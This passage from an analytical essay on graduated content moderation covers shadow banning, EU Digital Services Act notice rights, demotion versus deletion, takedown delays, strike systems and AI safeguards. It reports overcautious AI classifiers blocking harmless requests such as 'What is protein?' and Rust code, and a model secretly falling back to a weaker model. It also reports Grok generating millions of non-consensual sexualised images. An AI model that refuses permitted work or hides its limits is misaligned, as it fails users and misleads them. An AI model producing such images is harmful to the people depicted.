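This calculation leaves out everyone the safeguard did not flag. Once people know that Fable may secretly hold back, any AI researcher who gets a disappointing answer has reason to wonder whether it did. Hiding the limits could therefore have been wrong even if Anthropic was right about false positives.

Making the restrictions visible did not satisfy people who objected to the restrictions themselves. *Behold Mythos!*, published by DeepLearning.AI, compares them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others. By contrast, the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic can legitimately withhold help with AI research from competitors, and calls only the secrecy a serious mistake.

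### What must platforms tell users under EU law?

The Digital Services Act applies the same basic procedure to demotion as to removal.

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 3 | Defines content moderation to include demotion |
| Article 14 | Requires clear published rules, which the platform must apply objectively and proportionately |
| Article 17 | Requires a statement of reasons for each restriction, covering the measure, the rule, the facts, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it |
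| Article 20 | Gives users an internal complaints procedure, with staff supervising the decisions |
| Article 21 | Lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding |

Leerssen interprets Article 17 as a general ban on shadow banning. The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly, misleading advertising spam. A spammer whose advertisements are truthful is entitled to a notice, and so is someone who floods a platform with political messages. A new account with no followers has the same rights as one with a long record.

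Leerssen thinks a later version of the law could have more flexible exceptions, perhaps for repeat offenders. It could also separate the right to a notice from the right to an explanation and an appeal, because a short notice takes less work to provide and reveals less about how the classifier works. For now, Leerssen prefers a rule that errs towards openness, because it forces platforms to show why they need secrecy.

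Deciding what counts as a demotion is a harder problem. Every ranked feed places some posts below others, so a low position alone does not mean that the platform has penalised a post. Leerssen proposes starting from the score the platform calculates to predict engagement. If the platform gives a post 0.9 and then halves its score because a classifier flagged it, that is a demotion, and the platform should notify the author.

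If the platform instead changes how it calculates the 0.9, nobody gets a notice, even if the change affects the same posts. Facebook did something like this when it stopped counting "angry" reactions as engagement, after finding that they were strongly associated with low-quality content and disinformation. A platform could therefore avoid sending notices by building a controversial penalty into its basic formula. Regulators would have to examine the whole ranking system to find it.

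In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had not properly given Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, the reasons that Article 17 requires for making his account harder to find. In a parallel case, the court also found that X had violated EU data-protection law.

It is unclear how far other users can rely on such rulings. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against platforms in court. The European Commission enforces the rules for the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of their annual worldwide turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

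In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision against a platform under the Act. The decision concerned X's verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not shadow bans. X is challenging the fine, and the US government has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

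The Commission took a more relevant step on 3 December 2026, when it secured binding commitments from Meta. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports that Meta will simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions. This will help people whose content is demoted only if Meta also tells them about the demotion.

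### Do users of AI models have similar rights?

Peers reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties do not clearly give a person the right to know why ChatGPT refused a request. Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply to services that host content provided by users, and mainly cover restrictions on that content or on the user's account.

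Suppose a German biologist posts a question about a virus on Facebook and asks Fable the same question. If Facebook demotes the post, the biologist is entitled to a reason and an appeal. If Fable's classifier flags the request, the biologist gets a notice because Anthropic has chosen to provide one. In June, Anthropic initially chose not to provide such notices to AI developers.

Data-protection law may help, because it restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone who loses an AI account needed for work might be able to use this rule, but one answer from a weaker model is probably not significant enough. The EU's AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, and individual users cannot use them to appeal against a fallback.

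Anthropic's notices give users part of what Article 17 would. When outside software uses Fable, a blocked request returns a reason and a category. But users do not get an independent review.

A full explanation could be riskier for an AI model than for a platform, because telling an attacker which phrase triggered a classifier makes the next attempt easier. Using Leerssen's distinction between notices and explanations, a developer could always tell users that it had restricted them, keep the details private, and let an outside reviewer examine disputed cases.

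### Who reports shadow bans, and who has measured them?

Most evidence about unequal treatment on platforms comes from users' own accounts. Leerssen notes that sex workers, LGBT+ users and climate activists have alleged shadow bans, as has Donald Trump, without evidence, on behalf of conservatives. These accounts show who suspects unfair treatment, but they can be wrong. Some people blame a shadow ban for an ordinary drop in views, and others never notice a real one.

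For *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) spent about ten hours a week for five weeks observing moderation on r/FTM, a Reddit forum for transgender users, and in two sections of the live-streaming site Twitch. Reddit's tools hid removals, but volunteer moderators often posted explanations. On Twitch, viewers could see messages disappear from the chat, and some streamers discussed bans and appeals on air. This kind of research can show how people learn about moderation, but not whether transgender users lose more posts than others.

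Thach and colleagues also cite stronger evidence of deliberate discrimination. In 2020 reporters found that TikTok's leadership had told moderators to act disproportionately against posts by "ugly, poor, or disabled" users. The instructions show what TikTok intended, though not how many people they affected.

Measurements are less common. Jaidka and colleagues (2022) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for several kinds of shadow ban. Shadow bans were rare overall, but more likely for accounts that behaved like bots and less likely for verified accounts. Twitter was also more likely to push down replies from accounts that posted offensive or political tweets, whether left-wing or right-wing. The audit of TikTok discussed earlier likewise found no significant gap in reach between political sides.

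These results do not contradict the reports from marginalised users, because a political comparison says little about sex workers or transgender people. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. To measure unequal errors, researchers would have to calculate this separately for each group:

false-positive rate = harmless posts wrongly restricted / all harmless posts

A platform can apply one rule to everyone and still wrongly restrict some groups much more often than others. Thach and colleagues describe Facebook users who repeated hateful messages they had received to expose them, and had their posts removed just as their attackers did. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of posts that contain a certain slur. If 1 percent of one group's harmless posts quote the slur and 5 percent of another's do, the platform wrongly restricts 0.9 percent of the first group's harmless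 posts and 4.5 percent of the second's.

Counting restricted posts would not reveal this difference, because one group might also break the rules more often. Somebody has to judge which posts were harmless, but often only the platform has a complete record of what it restricted. Article 17 notices could help researchers recruit affected users and check their cases, although people who agree to take part may not be typical.

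### Which AI users do classifiers block?

For AI models, the clearest pattern in wrongful restrictions is by subject. The Understanding AI article reports that soon after Fable's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the same question worked a few days later. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic admitted its safeguards had been too strict.

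Programmers who write low-level software, which works directly with a computer's memory or operating system, seem to have had particular trouble. *False Positives*, an article on the trade site it-daily, reports that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block or a fallback. Both words are common in programming, and "unsafe" is a keyword in the language Rust. In some cases, Fable would not even look for unused code without switching to Opus.

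These examples are anecdotes, but Anthropic's own tests show the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 technical tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of trials, compared with fewer than 5 percent of ordinary sessions. The tasks are long and some involve security, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people who do this kind of work run into the limits far more often than the average user. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench, another programming test.

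The restrictions affected biologists more at first, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost everything in their field. Most of the harm from these restrictions probably falls on people with no bad intentions, since harmful requests are so rare.

Verified access shifts some of this burden onto people who don't qualify for it. Anthropic's Red Team Access is closed to individuals, and OpenAI's biology programme is closed to institutions without an existing agreement. A student, a new company or a scientist at a small institution may therefore have to do the same legitimate work with a weaker model.

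The US order against Fable and Mythos also excluded foreigners, regardless of their work. Some of this exclusion may be justified, because a developer can check a well-known American company more easily than an unknown researcher abroad. But the rules show only who is eligible, so measuring the actual disparity would require developers to publish how many applicants they accept and reject by country and type of institution.

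Verification may also weaken the pressure to fix classifiers. The organisations that qualify are often the ones whose complaints a developer is most likely to hear. Once they have their own access, the remaining false positives affect people with less influence.

### Is a milder penalty fairer?

A milder penalty is fairer to a person whom the platform would otherwise have punished more severely. It can be less fair overall if the platform applies it to many more people and checks its decisions less carefully. The total harm from mistakes is:

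total harm = mistakes that nobody corrects × average harm of each

The table uses invented figures. The harm to the author is 1 when a post is wrongly deleted and 0.2 when it is wrongly demoted. The platform is less careful about demotion, so 20 percent of its demotions are wrong, compared with 10 percent of its deletions.

| Measure | Posts restricted | Mistakes | Corrected on appeal | Total harm |
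|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a notice | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden demotion | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Demotion with a notice | 20,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 |

Hidden demotion does 16 times as much total harm as deletion, although each mistaken demotion is only a fifth as bad as a mistaken deletion. Notifying the people affected halves the difference. The reduction may be smaller, because people have less reason to appeal against a mild penalty, and a platform with 20 times as many decisions to review may review them badly.

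The result reverses if the platform demotes only the 1,000 posts it would otherwise have deleted. Even if it is wrong about 100 of them and corrects none, the harm is 20. So the fairness of demotion depends heavily on whether it replaces deletion or extends moderation to posts the platform would otherwise have left alone.

Facebook's COVID-19 figures suggest that demotion can affect many more items than removal does. The company labelled and reduced the visibility of about nine times as many items as it removed. If it made mistakes at the same rate in both cases and corrected the same share of them, mistaken demotions did less total harm than mistaken removals only if each did, on average, less than about a ninth as much harm.

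The comparison is similar for AI models. In the earlier example, fallback at the lower threshold caused no more total loss than refusal but affected five times as many harmless requests.

A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If the 4,000 mistaken demotions affect 4,000 authors, each loses the equivalent of 0.2 deleted posts, which most would hardly notice. If they affect 40 authors with 100 posts each, each author loses as much as if the platform had deleted 20 posts. Classifier errors are likely to be concentrated like this, because someone who programs in Rust or writes about abuse uses the same suspicious words every day.

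Platforms and developers could detect such cases by counting restrictions per person as well as per item. OpenAI already uses repeated flags as a reason to restrict an account. A company could also have someone check whether repeated flags come from the classifier making the same mistake.

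## When do graduated responses fail?

A graduated response fails if its mild steps come too late, leave a serious harm in place or never lead to anything stronger. It can also miss harm that builds up from actions that are each permitted. Because mild measures are easy to impose, they can spread to people who did nothing wrong.

### Acting too late

A late measure achieves little if most readers have already seen the post. Suppose a post's remaining audience halves at a steady rate, so that its half-life is the time it takes to get half the views it will ever get. The share of views still to come after t hours is:

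(1/2)^(t / half-life)

Removal prevents all of those views, and demotion prevents some of them.

| Half-life of the post | Views prevented by removal after 24 hours | Views prevented by an 80% cut in reach after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.02% | 57% |
| 20 hours | 44% | 77% |
| 5 days | 87% | 80% |

For the post with a two-hour half-life, removal beats the early cut only if the platform acts within about 1 hour and 40 minutes. For the post with a five-day half-life, the platform has about 40 hours, which is enough time for a person to review it properly.

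The half-life of a post varies widely between platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The paper's own model predicts more benefit from late removal than simple halving does, because posts in it keep attracting some responses long after the initial burst. The model also counts chains of harmful posts, which grow like the audience in the earlier sharing example. If each post directly prompts n further posts on average, a chain averages 1/(1 − n) posts, including the first.

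They fitted the model to tweets from late 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, n was 0.75, so a chain averaged four posts. The median half-life was under eight minutes, but in the model about 14 percent of direct responses come after the first day, when simple halving would leave almost none. Removing every harmful post at 24 hours lowers n to about 0.65 and shortens the average chain to 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29 percent. For #americafirst, where n was only 0.44, the reduction was 13 percent. Late removal therefore helps most with the most contagious material, since each response it prevents would have led to more.

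These estimates assume that harmful posts spread like other posts under the same hashtag, and that platforms meet the 24-hour limit. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated actual delays from 2024 data in the Digital Services Act database. Content that platforms removed as illegal had stayed up for an average of about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Copyright cases made up 92 percent of the YouTube entries, so that average is a poor guide to delays for threats or abuse. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days.

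Truong and colleagues then simulated illegal posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts. Removing posts after an average delay of less than nine hours cut the amount of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by roughly 95 percent or more. With an average delay of one day, removal cut the number of people who saw it by only about 60 percent, and with average delays beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to how much illegal content circulated. The one-day result looks better than Schneider and Rizoiu's partly because many posts are removed sooner than the average, half of them within 17 hours.

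Truong and colleagues suggest demoting doubtful posts while moderators review them, which would combine a fast, mild measure with a slower, more severe one. But platforms report that they usually act within a day of receiving a notice, so most of the delay seems to come before anyone has flagged the post. Demoting posts during review cannot shorten that earlier delay. Nextdoor's first filter had the same weakness, because it waited for members' reports.

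Some harms can also be prevented only before a certain date. *When transparency falls short* found that moderation delays on several platforms, including YouTube and Facebook, grew in the months after the 2024 European Parliament election. One possible explanation is that the platforms acted on election posts only after the vote, when even removal could no longer affect it.

### When one exposure is enough

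Demotion suits material whose harm builds up over many posts, such as climate change denial. In the paper behind the UCL podcast, Howard and Kira contrast this with the claim that drinking bleach cures Covid-19, which they would remove because a single post can lead someone who believes it to poison themselves.

A sexualised image of a real person, made without consent, also does serious harm on its own. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X where users could publicly ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, they began asking it to undress women and children in photos.

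Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make that figure about a fifth too high or too low.

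X and several governments responded in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | X restricts Grok's image tools to paying subscribers | Subscribers can still make the images |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | Users in most other countries keep access |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Grok's separate app and website |
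| 1 February | Indonesia says it will restore access under supervision | Depends on X keeping its promises |

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. It also gave X payment details that might identify offenders. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and make abusers easier to trace, but called it "the monetisation of abuse". The deepfakes expert Henry Ajder pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Ashley St. Clair, whose photos users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

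Even a large reduction in Grok's sexualised images would have left many in circulation. Nolan cites a researcher's count of about 6,700 an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 on five other leading deepfake sites. If the paywall had cut Grok's output by 90 percent, about 670 an hour would have remained, more than eight times that average.

The reduction would also have protected individual victims less than the total suggests. Suppose 20 people want to make such an image of the same woman, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being a paying subscriber. The chance that at least one of them can still do it is:

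1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the Philippines also blocked it. X's broader restriction followed within days, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that it covered premium subscribers. The blocks may have contributed to X's decision, but Britain was also threatening a ban at the time.

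The new restriction fit the harm better because it removed one function for everyone instead of limiting it to fewer people, but its coverage was incomplete. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* that it applied only in certain jurisdictions. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

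Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok, and that it sometimes produced sexualized images even after they told it that the people shown did not consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the service.

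Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok after X promised further safeguards. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia kept the option of suspending it again. Regulators in Europe have moved more slowly. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January and by mid-October was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could still see pornography on X without verifying their age, and X then changed its systems.

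The EU's investigation, opened in late January, was still under way in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A company that has not assessed a danger has no plan for where to start when it appears. Since the beginning of December, the EU has banned AI tools that undress people, which amounts to removing a whole category of product. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

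### Offenders who stay on the lower steps

In a strike system, a platform counts an account's violations and increases the penalty at set totals. The number of violations someone can commit before suspension also depends on how many the platform detects:

average violations before suspension = strikes required / share of violations detected

If a platform detects a fifth of violations, a three-strike rule allows 15 on average and a 17-strike rule allows 85.

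In a court filing that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs suing Meta cite testimony by a former head of safety at Instagram that accounts involved in sex trafficking faced suspension only at the 17th strike. Meta rejected the filing's allegations and said they relied on selectively chosen quotations. If the testimony is accurate, the main mistake was to use graduated penalties for trafficking at all, because even one case does grave harm.

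Long ladders also work poorly against determined offenders. Suppose 1,000 people break a rule for the first time, 900 stop after one warning, and 100 continue until the platform suspends them. Under a three-strike rule, the platform detects 1,200 violations. Under a 17-strike rule, it detects 2,600, and the 100 determined offenders commit all the additional ones.

Penalty ladders with very few steps punish too many harmless people. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts, someone who writes 300 of them a year gets three strikes on average. A three-strike rule without appeals or expiry dates would suspend more than half of these people within a year. A platform can reduce wrongful suspensions without giving serious offenders repeated chances by using separate ladders. It can allow more strikes for insults and suspend accounts for trafficking at the first violation, after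 human review.

There is little direct evidence about how many steps work best. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that automated moderation can increase adherence to a platform's rules, which supports having an early step for ordinary offences. Their finding does not show how many steps there should be or whether graduated responses stop people who ignore warnings.

Demotion may not lead to a stronger penalty. Howard and Kira note that demoted posts don't earn strikes towards a suspension. They count this as an advantage because a mistaken demotion does less harm. But it also means someone who posts only material just short of the removal threshold can continue indefinitely.

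Offenders can also escape escalating penalties by opening a new account. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements. Such advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. A three-strike rule would never suspend a scammer who uses each of 100 accounts for two violations, so the Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind the advertisements. Meta can still contest the findings.

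This case also shows how slowly a regulator can escalate. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. The problem had remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk reports.

### Permitted steps that add up

A platform that judges posts one at a time can miss harm that comes from seeing many of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which TikTok's software treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, even if the videos are about sadness or weight loss. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

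Each video might score 0.3 on a classifier with a demotion threshold of 0.8, so the platform would not limit any of them. Suppose such videos make up 5 percent of a teenager's feed, and their share grows by a fifth each day as the software responds to what the teenager watches. After ten days they make up 31 percent. Halving the share once would delay this growth by less than four days. A lasting limit has to apply to the teenager's total exposure, for example by capping these videos at 5 percent of the feed.

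AI agents can quickly combine permitted steps into a prohibited result. Suppose a company's agent may disclose total pay for any group of 10 or more employees but not anyone's individual salary. A user asks for the total for a department of 12 people, which is $960,000, and then for the same department without its manager, which is $870,000. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the manager earns $90,000. To prevent this, the software would have to check each request against earlier answers, including answers to other users who might share what they learn.

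Once the user knows the salary, the company can cut the agent's permissions but cannot take the information back. Similarly, a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. Even removal was incomplete for the Grok images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images also remained available through direct links after X removed the posts containing them.

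Graduated responses that start with a warning make sense only if the first violation does limited or reversible damage. Otherwise, the strongest limit has to apply before the action. For example, an image editor can refuse to edit photos of real people, or an agent can be required to get approval before it releases pay figures.

### Mild measures that spread too far

The opposite failure occurs when a measure is so cheap that the platform has no reason to use it sparingly. Suppose preventing all the damage from a harmful post is worth $2 to a platform. Deleting the post costs the platform $1 in reviews, appeals and bad publicity, while a hidden demotion costs 1 cent and prevents three-quarters of the damage.

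If deletion were the only option, the platform would delete posts with more than a 50 percent chance of being harmful. With hidden demotion, it would act on any post with more than a 0.7 percent chance, including some that are 99 percent likely to be harmless. The table shows how this threshold rises as the platform takes more of demotion's drawbacks into account.

| Costs the platform counts | Chance of harm above which it demotes |
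|---|---|
| 1 cent for a hidden demotion | 0.7% |
| 20 cents for a demotion with a notice and a right of appeal | 13% |
| The same 20 cents, plus 40 cents for the author's loss if the post is harmless | 32% |

A platform can also choose demotion because it is cheap, even when deletion would be better for the public. If a post is certain to be harmful, deleting it is worth $1 to this platform after costs, while hidden demotion is worth $1.49. The platform would choose demotion, which leaves a quarter of the harm in place.

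Stricter moderation can quickly suppress more harmless speech. *Public comment sentiment on educational videos* (2018) estimated the effect of deleting negative comments on TED talks on YouTube, which would also have prevented replies to those comments. A lenient threshold would have prevented about 4 percent of offensive replies and 1.5 percent of inoffensive ones. A very strict threshold would have prevented 62 percent of offensive replies but also 47 percent of inoffensive ones. Few platforms would openly delete half of a discussion, but quietly demoting it would meet much less resistance.

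Restrictions may harm the people they are meant to protect. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (2024) describes broad, opaque restrictions on accounts that advise drug users on reducing risk, and cites concerns that rules against self-harm content also silence supportive discussions. Howard and Kira cite research finding that demoting "borderline" nudity made it harder for sex workers to share safety advice.

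Howard and Kira attribute part of the problem to platforms' apparent practice of demoting posts that score slightly too low for removal. A post with such a score from a hate-speech classifier may be mild hate speech, or it may be an ordinary discussion of race that is hard to classify automatically. They recommend defining each category that a platform demotes and training a separate classifier to recognise it. They also want platforms to publish error rates for demotion, as some already do for removal.
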